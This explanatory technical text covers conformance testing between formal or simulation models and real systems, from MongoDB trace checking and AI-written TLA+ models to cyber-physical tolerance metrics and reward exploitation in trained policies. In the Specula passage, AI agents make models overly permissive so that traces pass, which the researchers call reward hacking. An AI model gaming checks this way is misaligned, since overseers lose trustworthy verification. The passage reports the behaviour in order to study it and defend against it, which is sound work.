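Checking a large system's logs against a model can take a lot of work. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, tried to check the MongoDB database server against an existing model of how its servers agree on which data are safely stored. Two engineers gave up after ten weeks. They had spent about a month finding places in the code where the program could log a consistent picture of its state. They checked the logs of five hand-written tests, and four of them violated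 the model.

Some differences were deliberate simplifications. The model assumed that the servers never had more than one leader, but the real system can briefly have two. Another difference came from a known flaw in the program, which counted new servers towards a majority before they had stored their data durably. This flaw stopped one check after four steps, leaving the remaining 2,683 steps unchecked. Making the model more realistic required adding or changing 252 of its 345 lines and increased TLC's search time from two seconds to 14 minutes.

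Microsoft had more success with the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the software behind one of its cloud ledgers. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports six serious bugs found by combining trace checking, model checking and ordinary tests. One bug let a server delete entries that the system had already guaranteed to keep. Existing tests had triggered this fault, but the conditions they checked were too weak to reveal it. Trace checking compared every logged step with the model and rejected the run.

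Connecting the first CCF model to the code took about two engineer-months, partly because the team had to improve TLC. A second, simpler model took about one engineer-week. The checks now run automatically as developers change the program, which matters because the model may no longer match the program after an update.

The search of the main CCF model covered about a hundred million states, while the tests of the code reached at most ten thousand. So the evidence that the code matches the model is much weaker than the evidence that the model is safe. Checking a log shows only that one run conformed to the model, so the engineers have to hope that their tests produce a wide enough variety of runs.

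Test generation worked better than trace checking at MongoDB. Hirschhorn modelled the rules by which mobile devices merge conflicting changes to a list. TLC crashed on one combination of changes, revealing an infinite loop in the product's algorithm. Hirschhorn removed the operation responsible and then generated 4,913 tests, one for each possible run with three participants, a three-item list and one change per participant. Davis reports that these tests covered every branch of the merging code, compared with 21% for the hand-written tests and 92% for millions of runs with random inputs.

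In February 2026, MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* described the same approach on a larger scale. The company generated 87,143 tests for its storage engine from a model with two keys and two transactions, and ran them in about 40 minutes. The tests cover that small case thoroughly, but they could still miss a fault that occurs only with three simultaneous transactions, just as short tests of the drinks machine miss the tenth sale.

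### When AI writes the model

AI is making both proofs and models easier to produce. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) provides tools for AI agents to construct proofs about TLA+ models of real systems. Experts used to take months to write these models, and *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can write them from a program's source code.

The conformance score is the share of the program's logged actions that replay in the formal model without a mismatch. Language models from mid-2025 scored between 80% and 100% on a simple lock of about 200 lines of code. On Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, only one of four language models produced a formal model that the TLC model checker could run well enough to score, and it scored 8% or 15%, depending on the method.

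A year later, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with *Specula*, a system in which AI agents write a TLA+ model of a program, add logging to the program, compare the two and repair the mismatches. On five other large programs, its TLA+ models scored 100% for conformance. The same language model scored 70% on its own and 75% with standard TLA+ tools. Across 48 programs, Specula found 249 bugs, including a deadlock that had been in a widely used library for at least five years. Checking one program typically cost $57 and took less than four hours.

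An agent whose task is to make recorded runs replay in a model can succeed by making the model too permissive. One agent modelling the database Kudu let a server overwrite the end of its log with whatever the leader sent. The recorded runs then replayed correctly, but the model also allowed a delayed message to erase entries that the system had already committed. Cheng and colleagues treat such repairs as reward hacking. Trace checking alone cannot catch them because it tests only whether the model allows what the program did, so a model that allowed everything would always pass.

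Specula therefore also checks each repaired model against safety properties that the protocol is supposed to guarantee. The repaired Kudu model failed one of them because it allowed two servers to disagree about committed data. This check depends on having the right properties. AI agents write these too, and they had to revise the properties for 36 of the 48 programs.

Permissive models are less dangerous for proofs than for training. Their extra behaviour cannot make a false property provable, but an agent trained in a simulator built from such a model could learn to depend on outcomes that never occur in the real program.

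Specula's results show that a model can pass trace checking and still be wrong. After a model passed, Specula searched it for violations of the safety properties and tried to reproduce each one in the real program. About 48% were real bugs. Another 49% were not reproduced, and the agents used them to correct the model or the properties. Cheng and colleagues do not formally guarantee that the corrected models match the code, and they warn that some differences may remain undetected.

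## How is the gap measured for physical and random systems?

A tester can require a database to return exactly the value its model predicts, but this doesn't work for a car, whose speed varies continuously. No two stops on the same road produce exactly the same speeds, so if the model predicts a single speed for each moment, every real car fails at the first measurement. The tester then cannot distinguish a car that is off by a millimetre per second from one with no brakes.

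Bisimilarity is a strict form of equivalence in which each system can match every step of the other. In *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015) object that most pairs of continuous systems are not bisimilar, so an engineer who checks for it usually learns only that the systems differ. In practice, engineers run both systems on the same inputs and measure how far apart the outputs are.

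Some distance between a model and the real system is unavoidable. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute this to limited numerical precision, drifting clocks, inexpensive components and unmodelled surroundings. They also explain why engineers can't discard the model and only test the real system against its specification. Engineers may be unable to see much of what happens inside a bought-in component, some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans, and much of what a complex machine does isn't covered by any requirement. If the machine stays close to a trusted model, its unspecified behaviour stays close too. This matters for a trained agent, whose reward can depend on behaviour that no safety requirement mentions.

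### Matching outputs in value and time

Abbas and colleagues give the model and the real system the same input and record both outputs as a series of samples. The outputs are (τ,ε)-close if every sample in each output has a partner in the other that is less than τ seconds away and differs from it by less than ε. In a system that switches between modes, such as gears, partners must also come after the same number of switches. Two systems are (τ,ε)-close if their outputs are close for every starting state and every input, up to a chosen test duration.

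The time tolerance is useful when an output changes suddenly. Suppose the model's brake pressure jumps from 0 to 50 bar, and the real valve opens 0.02 seconds later. For those 0.02 seconds the outputs differ by 50 bar, as much as if the valve had never opened. With τ = 0.03 seconds, each sample can be matched to a sample with the same value in the other output, so ε can be tiny.

One can test for closeness by searching for an input that breaks it. Abbas and colleagues score each pair of runs by how far it is from violating the tolerances, with a negative score meaning a violation. They search for the input with the lowest score using simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

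Looser tolerances are always easier to meet, so a binary search can find the smallest ε for a given τ. The tester starts with one value of ε for which testing finds a violation and one for which it does not, tries the value halfway between them, and repeats. Abbas and colleagues used this method to compare a simple model of an automatic transmission with a much more detailed commercial engine simulator, which stood in for the real system. With τ fixed at half a millisecond, 31 rounds brought ε to about 4.883 for runs of 104 seconds. The output combined engine speed in revolutions per minute with car speed in miles per hour, so the meaning of this ε for either speed depends on how the two are scaled.

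The result is also a lower bound, because the search may have missed a worse input. Another of their experiments shows how easily this happens. They altered a 16-mode navigation benchmark in 15 ways and required that whenever a copy and the original were in different modes, they match again within half a second. They ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests each on every copy. For three copies, every search found a violation on its first test. For another, 13 searches found one and seven used up all their tests without finding it. No search found a violation in three other copies, which is good evidence, but not proof, that they meet the requirement. In theory, the probability that simulated annealing finds an existing violation approaches one as the search continues, but this doesn't tell a tester when to stop.

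### When the order of events matters

(τ,ε)-closeness can hold even when events happen in a different order. Suppose a modelled car steers one degree to the right and, a tenth of a second later, one degree to the left, while the real car steers left first and then right. If τ is slightly more than a tenth of a second, every sample in one output has a sample of the same value within τ in the other, so the outputs are close for any ε. But only the modelled car meets a requirement to steer right first.

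Deshmukh and colleagues use the Skorokhod metric instead. It treats one output as a curve drawn on an elastic strip, which can be stretched or compressed in places, but not cut or folded, to line the curve up with the other output. Each way of stretching is scored by its largest shift in time or its largest remaining difference in value, whichever is larger. Engineers first scale time and value to make them comparable. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest score that any stretching can achieve. For the two steering cars it is at least one degree, because no stretching can swap the two turns.

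Since the order is preserved, a timed requirement that holds for the model also holds for the real system, with the same structure but looser bounds. Suppose the modelled car always stops between 3 and 5 seconds after a command, and the real car's output is within a distance of 0.1 of the model's. The real car then stops between 2.8 and 5.2 seconds after the command, because the command and the stop can each shift by 0.1 seconds. Thresholds on speed or position loosen similarly.

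Deshmukh and colleagues built a tool that searches for inputs with a large Skorokhod distance. In one of their case studies, two copies of a model differed only in the numerical method used to solve their equations, and this difference was enough to violate a requirement on how quickly the system settles. The motorway simulator's coarse time step was a similar fault.

### How much margin a proof needs

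A tolerance is useful for safety only if the proof leaves room for it. Let y be the car's position over time, and let C(y) be the smallest distance between the car and the line during the run, with a negative sign if the car crosses. Suppose that C changes by at most L for each unit by which the output changes:

|C(y_model) − C(y_real)| ≤ L · d(y_model, y_real)

where d is the distance between the outputs. If the outputs differ by at most ε for the same input, then

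C(y_real) ≥ C(y_model) − Lε

So a margin above Lε in the model guarantees that the real system is safe. This is transference, in its simplest form.

If C is a car's distance from a fixed line, L is 1, so an ε of half a metre means the margin must exceed half a metre. If C is the distance between two cars, both positions can be wrong in opposite directions, so L is 2 and the margin must exceed one metre. C has to change gradually, because no L exists for a measure that jumps at the line from 1 for a safe run to 0 for a crash.

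The earlier wet-road example can serve as a check. At full braking, the modelled car stops in 33.3 metres and the real car in 50, so their positions differ by up to 16.7 metres. The modelled car must therefore stop more than 16.7 metres short of the line. To do that, it has to start braking more than 50 metres from the line, just as the real car must on the wet road.

The policy that training selected has a margin of zero in the model, so transference guarantees nothing about it, however small ε is. Engineers can avoid this by writing the margin into the specification, for instance by requiring a proof that the car stays at least 17 metres from the line, although the agent will then use up any distance beyond that.

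Shifts in time need no extra margin when the obstacle is stationary, because every recorded position of the real car is within ε of a modelled position. They do matter if the obstacle moves independently of the car, like a train at a level crossing. A car that moves at up to V metres per second can be Vτ metres further along than the model predicts, so the margin must exceed L(ε + Vτ). At 20 m/s, a shift of 0.05 seconds makes Vτ one metre. The samples also don't show what happens between them. Deshmukh and colleagues interpolate linearly between samples, bound the interpolation error, and add twice that bound to the measured distance.

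### Models that predict a range

Instead of attaching a tolerance to a single prediction, engineers can make the model predict a range. Its reachable set contains all the outputs that it allows at a given time. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if, for every test case and every time step k,

Y_k(real system) ⊆ Y_k(model)

where Y_k is the reachable set at step k. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of inputs.

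Given containment, if the model's reachable sets never touch an unsafe region, the real system never enters it. The proof needs no further margin, because the sets already include the uncertainty. Containment is also necessary for every safety property of the model to hold in the real system. If the real car can have a speed at some moment that the model rules out, then "the car never has that speed at that moment" is a safety property that holds in the model and fails on the road. Like ioco, however, containment does not prevent reward exploitation.

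Engineers build such a model from data in three steps, which a small invented example can illustrate. They begin with an ordinary model that makes one prediction. Suppose it says that a car slows by 5 m/s every second. Three test stops from 20 m/s give these speeds:

| Time since braking began | Model | Stop A | Stop B | Stop C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 m/s | 15.2 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| 2 seconds | 10 m/s | 10.5 | 9.3 | 11.2 |

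They then add uncertain terms where the model may be wrong. Here the speed lost each second may differ from 5 by up to α, and the speedometer may be off by up to β. The model now predicts a speed of 15 ± (α + β) after one second and 10 ± (2α + β) after two.

Finally, they look for the smallest ranges that contain all the data. Stop C is the furthest from the prediction both times, so α + β must be at least 0.6 and 2α + β at least 1.2. The two ranges have a total width of 6α + 4β, which reaches its minimum of 3.6 when α = 0.6 and β = 0. Attributing all the error to the speedometer would require β = 1.2 and give a total width of 4.8. The finished model therefore allows any braking strength from 4.4 to 5.6 m/s², and a safety proof has to allow for a stopping distance of 45.5 metres instead of 40.

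The procedure attributed the differences to the brakes because this made the ranges narrower within the two seconds of data, although the data do not show that the brakes caused them. This choice affects what the model predicts beyond those two seconds. After three seconds, uncertain braking allows speeds of 5 ± 1.8 m/s, but an uncertain speedometer would still allow only 5 ± 1.2 m/s.

Realistic problems have the same form, with many more terms and measurements. Each is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Lützow and Althoff point out that checking containment for a finite number of measurements cannot prove it in general.

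### Reproducing whole runs

Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, so a real system can pass even if no run of the model produces the same sequence of states. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a modelled pendulum that a disturbance moves to an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next step. The reachable set contains both angles at both steps, so a real pendulum that is at a and then at −a passes the check.

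Trace conformance is stricter, because a single run of the model must reproduce the whole sequence of outputs. It transfers requirements that connect different moments, such as "after every swerve, the car returns to its lane". Ioco requires the same kind of containment when the model accepts every input. Simulation conformance is stricter still, because the model must also reproduce the system's internal states. It transfers requirements about those states, but someone has to measure the states.

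Lützow and colleagues wrote a program, ConfID, that can build a model for any of the three relations. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the one in the model, using 200 runs to build each model and 100 new runs to test it. These are the averages over 50 repetitions:

| Relation the model was built for | New runs that pass as reachset-conformant | As trace-conformant | As simulation-conformant |
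|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The model built for reachset conformance could not reproduce any new run in full. It would still support a proof that the pendulum never swings too far, but an agent trained on its runs would not have practised on the real pendulum's behaviour.

Stricter relations can enlarge a model's reachable sets surprisingly little. For a simulated quadrotor, the trace-conformant model's reachable sets were only about 1% larger than those of the reachset-conformant model, and the program found the trace-conformant model faster. Simulation conformance made the sets about 67% larger. In 2024 Lützow and Althoff had preferred reachset conformance partly because most methods could establish trace conformance only approximately.

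ConfID replaces nonlinear equations with linear approximations and widens the model's uncertainty to compensate for the resulting error. When Lützow and colleagues left out this widening for the quadrotor, the share of new runs that passed the simulation test fell to about 70% at the largest disturbances, compared with 96% when they included it.

### How many runs are enough?

In the example with three stops, only stop C determined the answer, and the ranges would be the same without A and B. A linear program with d adjustable numbers has at most d such decisive runs, if its solution is unique and no unusual ties occur. Now add one new run to the n old ones, and suppose that all n + 1 came about in the same way, so that their order is random. The new run can fall outside the old ranges only if it is one of the decisive runs in the enlarged set. The probability of this is at most d/(n + 1),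 so on average

coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1)

where coverage is the probability that a new run stays inside the ranges throughout. For the three stops, with d = 2 and n = 3, this guarantees 50%.

An average can hide an unlucky set of test runs, so Lützow and colleagues also give a bound with a stated confidence. For a pendulum model with five adjustable numbers, 500 runs guarantee coverage of at least 95% with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. They checked a 99% confidence bound by building 2,400 pendulum models from different sets of runs. Coverage fell below the bound in five models, fewer than the 24 allowed by the theory.

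Lützow and colleagues also used recorded data from an industrial robot arm. With 200 half-second recordings, the trace-conformant model reproduced about 98% of new ones. The new recordings came from the same 34 movements as the old, so the result does not show how well the model would predict a different movement. They state that the guarantees hold only if the test runs come from the same distribution as later use, and not under changed operating conditions.

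### A brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to a real car brake. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h, each for 1.5 seconds, with the same disk, pads and commanded pressure (54 bar). The stops differed in temperature and in whether the disk was dry, wet or corroded.

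No single set of ordinary predictions fitted all the stops. When the researchers fitted one model to six of the stops together, its squared error in pressure was nearly eight times that of the worst model fitted to a single stop. Engineers would need 96 models to have a separate one for each combination of conditions, even with coarse temperature bands.

A single reachset-conformant model with six uncertain terms contained all six stops used to fit it, as the fitting required, and also the two stops that the researchers had held back. The held-back stops were a fairly easy test, because both were on a dry disk at moderate temperature, while the six used for fitting included the wet and corroded ones. With six adjustable numbers and six runs, the formula guarantees coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%, and 95% would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues say that useful guarantees would need considerably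 more stops and, above all, varied commands. Since every stop used the same pressure command, the guarantee does not extend to a driver or a policy that pumps the brake.

They also changed the brake's software by doubling the pressure controller's gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Pressure then built up faster, and part of the next recorded stop fell outside the old ranges. The researchers widened the ranges to include the new stop and left the model's equations unchanged. The model then agreed with the new recording, but a single run after the change is far too little data for a new coverage guarantee.

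### Joining tested parts

The brake study's main theoretical result is that engineers can test parts separately and then combine their models. If each part's model is reachset-conformant, so is the combined model, whether the parts work in sequence, side by side or in a feedback loop.

If two parts are in sequence and the pressure model's range contains the real pressure, the friction model receives that whole range as input, including the real pressure, so its range contains the real braking torque. In a feedback loop, the same argument applies one time step at a time, as long as each input depends only on earlier outputs. If the connection between two parts is not known exactly, a range that contains its possible effects is enough.

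This can save a lot of testing. A system with five parts, each available in four variants, has 1,024 combinations, but engineers only need to model the 20 variants. Lützow and colleagues tried this by modelling the brake's hydraulic unit as a black box with a small neural network and adding a separate model of friction. The combined model's ranges contained all eight recorded stops, but they were wider than those of a model fitted to the whole brake at once.

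The guarantees combine less well than the ranges do, because each part can miss a new run and so the numbers of adjustable terms add up. The hydraulic model has 18 terms and the friction model has three. With 21 terms and eight runs, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no coverage. Guaranteeing 95% coverage would take 419 runs. The runs used to test each part must also resemble what that part will experience in the assembled system.

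### When outcomes are random

With enough noise, the only ε that holds for every run may be too large to be useful. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore allow a small share of exceptions. Two systems are (ε,δ)-conformant for a given input, which may itself be random, if

P( d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where Y₁ and Y₂ are their random outputs and d is a distance such as the largest difference at any moment. Here δ is the share of runs that may exceed ε, and not the one-step error of the simulation lemma.

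Qin and colleagues decided against comparing the two probability distributions directly. If one system always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 0.001, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, is infinite. Total variation has a similar weakness when two precise predictions of a car's speed do not overlap. A divergence can also be zero while individual runs are far apart.

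A large ε can come from noise present in both systems as well as from an error in the model. Suppose two machines each output a random number between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. One machine is a perfect copy of the other, and an agent would earn the same average reward from both. But a pair of their outputs differs by at most 1 in only 19% of runs, so they look badly matched under (ε,δ)-conformance.

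To estimate ε, Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tester runs both systems n times, calculates the distance for each pair of runs, and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. If a new pair comes about in the same way, its distance is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order. With 19 old pairs, for example, the new distance has a one-in-20 chance of being the largest of all, so the largest old distance is a valid ε for δ = 0.05. In general, one takes the distance in place

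p = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, this is the 951st smallest. If p is larger than n, there are too few pairs for the method to give a finite ε. A δ of one in a million would therefore require at least 999,999 pairs. The argument resembles the one about decisive runs, with ε as the only adjustable number.

One of the case studies uses two versions of a simple simulated car with random disturbances to its position. For δ = 0.05 and the largest difference at any moment, the results were:

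| Pairs of runs used | Estimated ε | Share of 1,000 new pairs within ε |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.783 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.716 | 95.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.712 | 95.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.712 | 95.2% |

The estimate from 50 pairs was conservative here, partly by luck. For a different distance, which accumulates over the whole run, the ε from 50 pairs covered only 93.7% of new pairs. The guaranteed 95% is an average over all the sets of pairs a tester might have drawn. True coverage typically varies by nearly three percentage points between sets of 50 pairs, and by less than one between sets of 1,000. The Skorokhod distance gave a smaller ε of 0.662 with 3,000 pairs, as expected, because it allows for shifts in time.

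Transference works as before, except that the failure probabilities add. Suppose the first car has a safety margin above Lε in at least 95% of runs, and the two outputs are within ε of each other in at least 95%. In the worst case, the exceptions fall in different runs, so the second car is safe in at least 90% of runs. If L is 1, the first car needs a margin of about 0.71. A 90% guarantee is far too weak for a car that makes thousands of trips, and improving it requires more runs and a smaller δ for both 95% bounds.

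The limit ε doesn't measure how far the exceptions exceed it, so Qin and colleagues also measure the average distance in the worst 5% of runs, known as the conditional value at risk. For the simulated car it was 0.786 with 3,000 pairs, so the exceptions were typically only about 10% beyond ε. The average safety shortfall in the second car's worst 5% of runs exceeds the first car's by at most L times this average distance.

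If a policy's total reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, its expected rewards in the model and in reality differ by at most L times the plain average distance between runs. This limits e(π), the error that training can exploit, for the policy the testers ran.

All these estimates assume that later inputs are generated in the same way as the test inputs. For inputs that an attacker or someone else might choose deliberately, Qin and colleagues define a stricter version in which ε must hold even for the worst input. They test a grid of inputs and add an allowance for how much the distance can change between neighbouring grid points. Their proof bounds the failure probability at each grid point separately, so a guarantee for all of them at once requires dividing δ by the number of points. With 50 time steps and ten possible inputs at each, a full grid has 10⁵⁰ points. Testers therefore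 usually have to draw inputs from some distribution, and the inputs a policy chooses can move away from that distribution as it learns.

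## Why can a model that passes its tests still be exploited?

A conformance guarantee holds for inputs like those the testers used, and training changes the inputs. Suppose testers compare the braking model with the real car on recordings of a cautious driver, who starts to brake 60 metres before the line. Stopping at the line from 20 m/s then takes a deceleration of 400/(2 × 60), or 3.3 m/s². The model can brake at up to 6 m/s² and the real car on the wet road at up to 4 m/s², so both can stop in time. Their positions agree at every moment, and the measured ε is zero. The agent then trains in the model and learns to start braking 33.3 metres before the line, which takes 6 m/s², a deceleration that does not appear in the recordings.

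### What a hundred clean runs allow

Tests can miss hard braking even if the driver sometimes brakes hard. A run counts as a violation if the model and the car differ by more than the agreed tolerance. If 100 independent runs produce no violations, the violation rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, as with the random tests of the drinks machine.

This figure applies to further runs by the same driver. Suppose the trained policy makes some kinds of run likelier than they were in the tests, by a factor of at most κ. Then

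violation rate under the policy ≤ κ × violation rate in the tests

With κ = 50 the bound is about 150%, which rules nothing out.

The worst case that the formula allows can occur. Suppose the driver brakes harder than 4 m/s² in 2% of runs and the trained policy does so in every run, so κ is 50. There is a 13% chance that 100 test runs contain no hard stop, in which case the model passes every test even though the policy violates the tolerance every time it drives. Lowering the policy's bound to 3% would take about 5,000 clean runs by the driver. If the driver never brakes that hard, κ is infinite and no number of runs is enough.

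Small changes in behaviour can produce a large κ. If the policy is 1.5 times as likely as the driver to choose a certain action at each of ten steps, the run made up of those actions is about 58 times as likely. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this multiplication by comparing how often the policy and the tests reach each combination of state and action. Their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of any rival is, apart from the planner's own error, a product of three numbers:

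- the model's average one-step error in the tests
- the mean of two factors like κ, one for the trained policy and one for the rival
- a constant that grows with the square of the horizon.

Some systems reach this bound exactly. Nobody knows the trained policy's factor before training, so testers must allow for the worst policy that training could select. Testing all combinations of state and action equally often limits the factor to the number of combinations, which is 200 for a system with 100 states and two actions. But testers can rarely put a real system into any state they like.

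*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) contains a real example. Researchers simulated a set of products under one policy and compared the predictions with what had happened. The predictions were more accurate for products that had actually operated under that policy than for products that had operated under an older one. Part of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the older policy would have led to different results.

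### A margin that makes things worse

Engineers can turn a measured error into a safety margin, but the margin has the same weakness. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a number x must never fall below zero. In the model, x changes at the rate u, which the controller sets. In reality, x changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a control meant to raise x lowers it.

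Suppose testers hold u at −0.1 for ten seconds, from random starting points between 0 and 1. The real x rises, so every test is safe. The model's error never exceeds 0.63 in 95% of these runs, so the engineers adopt 0.63 as their margin. A standard safety rule might then require the modelled rate of change to be at least 0.63 − 0.5x. Near zero, the new controller therefore makes x rise quickly in the model but fall quickly in reality. The real x drops below zero within about two seconds from every starting point, and a larger margin would make it fall faster.

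The margin was correct for the policy the testers ran. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular because the margin determines the controller, the controller determines which errors occur, and those errors determine the margin.

### Fixed commands and reacting policies

Many conformance tests give the model and the real system the same fixed sequence of inputs. A policy reacts to what it observes, so a small error changes its next action, which changes what it observes next.

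Suppose a car is 10 centimetres to the right of the centre of its lane, and every tenth of a second the policy orders a sideways correction. In the model the correction happens by the next step, but the real car takes one step longer. For any fixed sequence of orders, the two outputs are identical except for a shift of a tenth of a second, so a test with a slightly larger time tolerance accepts the model. An agent that earns reward for staying in the centre learns to correct the whole offset at once. These are the offsets in centimetres, with negative numbers for the left:

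| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction, model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full correction, real car | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Quarter correction, model | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Quarter correction, real car | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

At step 1 the real car has not yet moved, so the full-correction policy issues a second correction and the car overshoots. The car then weaves from side to side forever. A policy that corrects a quarter of the offset each time steadies the real car, but it earns less reward in the model, so training does not select it.

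The tolerance causes this problem. If the model could reproduce every real run exactly, for every sequence of inputs, it could also reproduce the runs of a reacting policy. With a tolerance, testers need to put a policy in the loop. Singh found some support for this in a secondary test. Running the original team's walking policy inside each learned simulator gave a good ranking of how well the simulators' own policies later performed.

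### What the test data leave out

Engineers often record a system while it is working well. Singh's recordings of the walking robot contained no falls, so testing the simulators on held-out recordings would not have shown that they failed to predict falls.

Recordings can also leave out a variable that matters. Suppose drivers brake hard when the road looks dry and gently when it looks wet, and nobody records the state of the road. Whenever a driver requested 6 m/s², the car achieved it, so a model in which the car can always brake at 6 m/s² fits all the data. A policy trained on that model, with no input for the state of the road, will command 6 m/s² on wet roads too, where the car may not be able to brake that hard. More recordings of these drivers would not expose the error, because they brake gently on wet roads.

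*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) proves that such data cannot certify a simulator without strong assumptions, for example that nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and its result. The data can still refute a simulator. Suppose drivers braked hard in 70% of stops and always stopped in time when they did. If they had braked hard in every stop, between 70% and 100% would have ended in time, since nobody knows what would have happened in the other 30%. This refutes a simulator that predicts 60%, but not one that predicts 100%. The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990, and the paper extends them to sequences of actions. Testers who choose the braking strength at random avoid the problem, because their choice cannot depend on the water.

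Finally, the 3% figure assumes that nobody used the 100 test runs to choose the model. A model with a violation rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. If engineers try 50 such models, each wrong in different situations, the chance that at least one passes is about 91%. A model repaired only on the runs that failed will always pass the old tests, even if it is still wrong elsewhere.

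### Testing with the trained policy

The most direct remedy is to run the finished policy on the real system and compare those runs with the model. Then κ is 1, the tests include the policy's reactions, and 100 clean runs give the 3% bound for the policy that engineers will use.

The main drawback of such tests is that they are dangerous. The first test of the late-braking policy sends a real car across the line at 11.5 m/s, so engineers need a test track or a driver ready to take over. The guarantee also covers only this policy, so κ is unknown again if the agent trains further.

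Testers can instead search for the input on which the model and the real system differ most. For the braking car, one stop at full strength is enough to show the difference, because the model stops in 33.3 metres and the car needs 50. Qin and colleagues' worst-case definition of conformance suits a policy in training because the policy chooses its inputs for a purpose, although it is not an attacker.

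If the model and the system differ little even on the worst permitted input, they will also differ little on whatever permitted inputs a policy later chooses. But this test compares responses to the same inputs, so it would not have exposed the weaving car. The search may also miss the worst input, as earlier results with simulated annealing showed. And the worst input may be one that no sensible policy would choose, such as full braking on ice. Engineers must then accept a very wide margin or rule the input out.

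In an older method called persistent excitation, control engineers vary the inputs enough to exercise all of a system's behaviour. Ross and Bagnell object that its guarantees require the real system to be one of the models under consideration, which is a strong assumption.

### Must testing and retraining ever end?

When a test of the trained policy reveals an error, engineers repair the model and retrain, and the new policy makes the old tests out of date. Ross and Bagnell turned this routine into an algorithm. In each round, half the new data come from running the current policy on the real system and half from a fixed source, such as an expert's demonstrations. The algorithm adds them to the earlier data, fits a model to the whole collection, and computes a new policy. Because of the even split, no combination of state and action is more than twice as likely under the current policy as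 in that round's data.

The resulting guarantee no longer contains the unknown factor for the trained policy. If some model in the chosen class fits all the collected data, the algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as any other policy whose situations the fixed source covers well. Ross and Bagnell tested the method on simulated helicopter aerobatics.

The condition about the class of models is important. Suppose the model has a single number for braking strength, and the car can take either a short wet route with many stops, where the true value is 4, or a long dry route with few stops, where it is 6. Engineers who fit the model only to the latest data may never finish:

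1. With a value of 6, the agent prefers the short route, and the tests there show that the value should be 4.
2. With a value of 4, all those stops take too long, so the agent prefers the long route, and the tests there show that the value should be 6.

Keeping all the data prevents the cycle, but the model's braking strength is still wrong. An even mixture of the data gives a braking strength of about 5, so on the wet route the agent brakes 40 metres before a stop and crosses the line at 8.9 m/s. A model in which braking strength depends on the road would fix this error.

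The alternation must end if the list of candidate models is finite and includes the right one, and every failed test eliminates at least one candidate. For example, with candidate braking strengths from 3 to 8 in steps of 0.1, at most 50 rounds can fail. Without these conditions, the alternation may never end. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee applies to the average over many rounds, so the policies may keep changing, and the last one may not be the best.

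Engineers can still stop after any round in which the current policy passes fresh tests, as long as it is not trained afterwards, but they should allow for the number of rounds. If they plan up to ten rounds of 100 runs and want 95% confidence overall, each round gets a tenth of the permitted 5% risk. A round with no violations then shows that the violation rate is below 5.2%, instead of below 3%.

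In each round, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set a margin by measuring the model's error under the current policy and adding an allowance for how much the policy update could increase it. The allowance depends on the new margin, so they solve an equation with the margin on both sides. Their probabilistic safety guarantee then holds in every round rather than only at the end. To calculate the allowance, engineers must know how strongly a change in the policy can affect the system's runs. The margins also converge only under certain conditions.

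Without such a limit, learning from fresh data can itself be dangerous. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a "downward spiral" that can begin when an agent trained in a simulator continues to learn on a real robot. The agent's estimates of future reward are wrong in unfamiliar states, so it learns to repeat actions it overrates. These actions take it to states where its estimates are even worse.

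### A game against a policy that looks for errors

Ross and Bagnell's algorithm tests the model where a reward-seeking policy happens to go. In May 2026, Dann and colleagues published a method that deliberately looks for errors. They treat the learning of a simulator as a game in which one player chooses a policy to make the gap between modelled and real reward as large as possible, and the other adjusts the model to make that gap small:

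min over models of ( max over policies π of | J_real(π) − J_model(π) | )

If the result of the game is v, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most v, so an agent that picks the best policy in the model does at most 2v worse in reality than it would with the policy that is best in reality.

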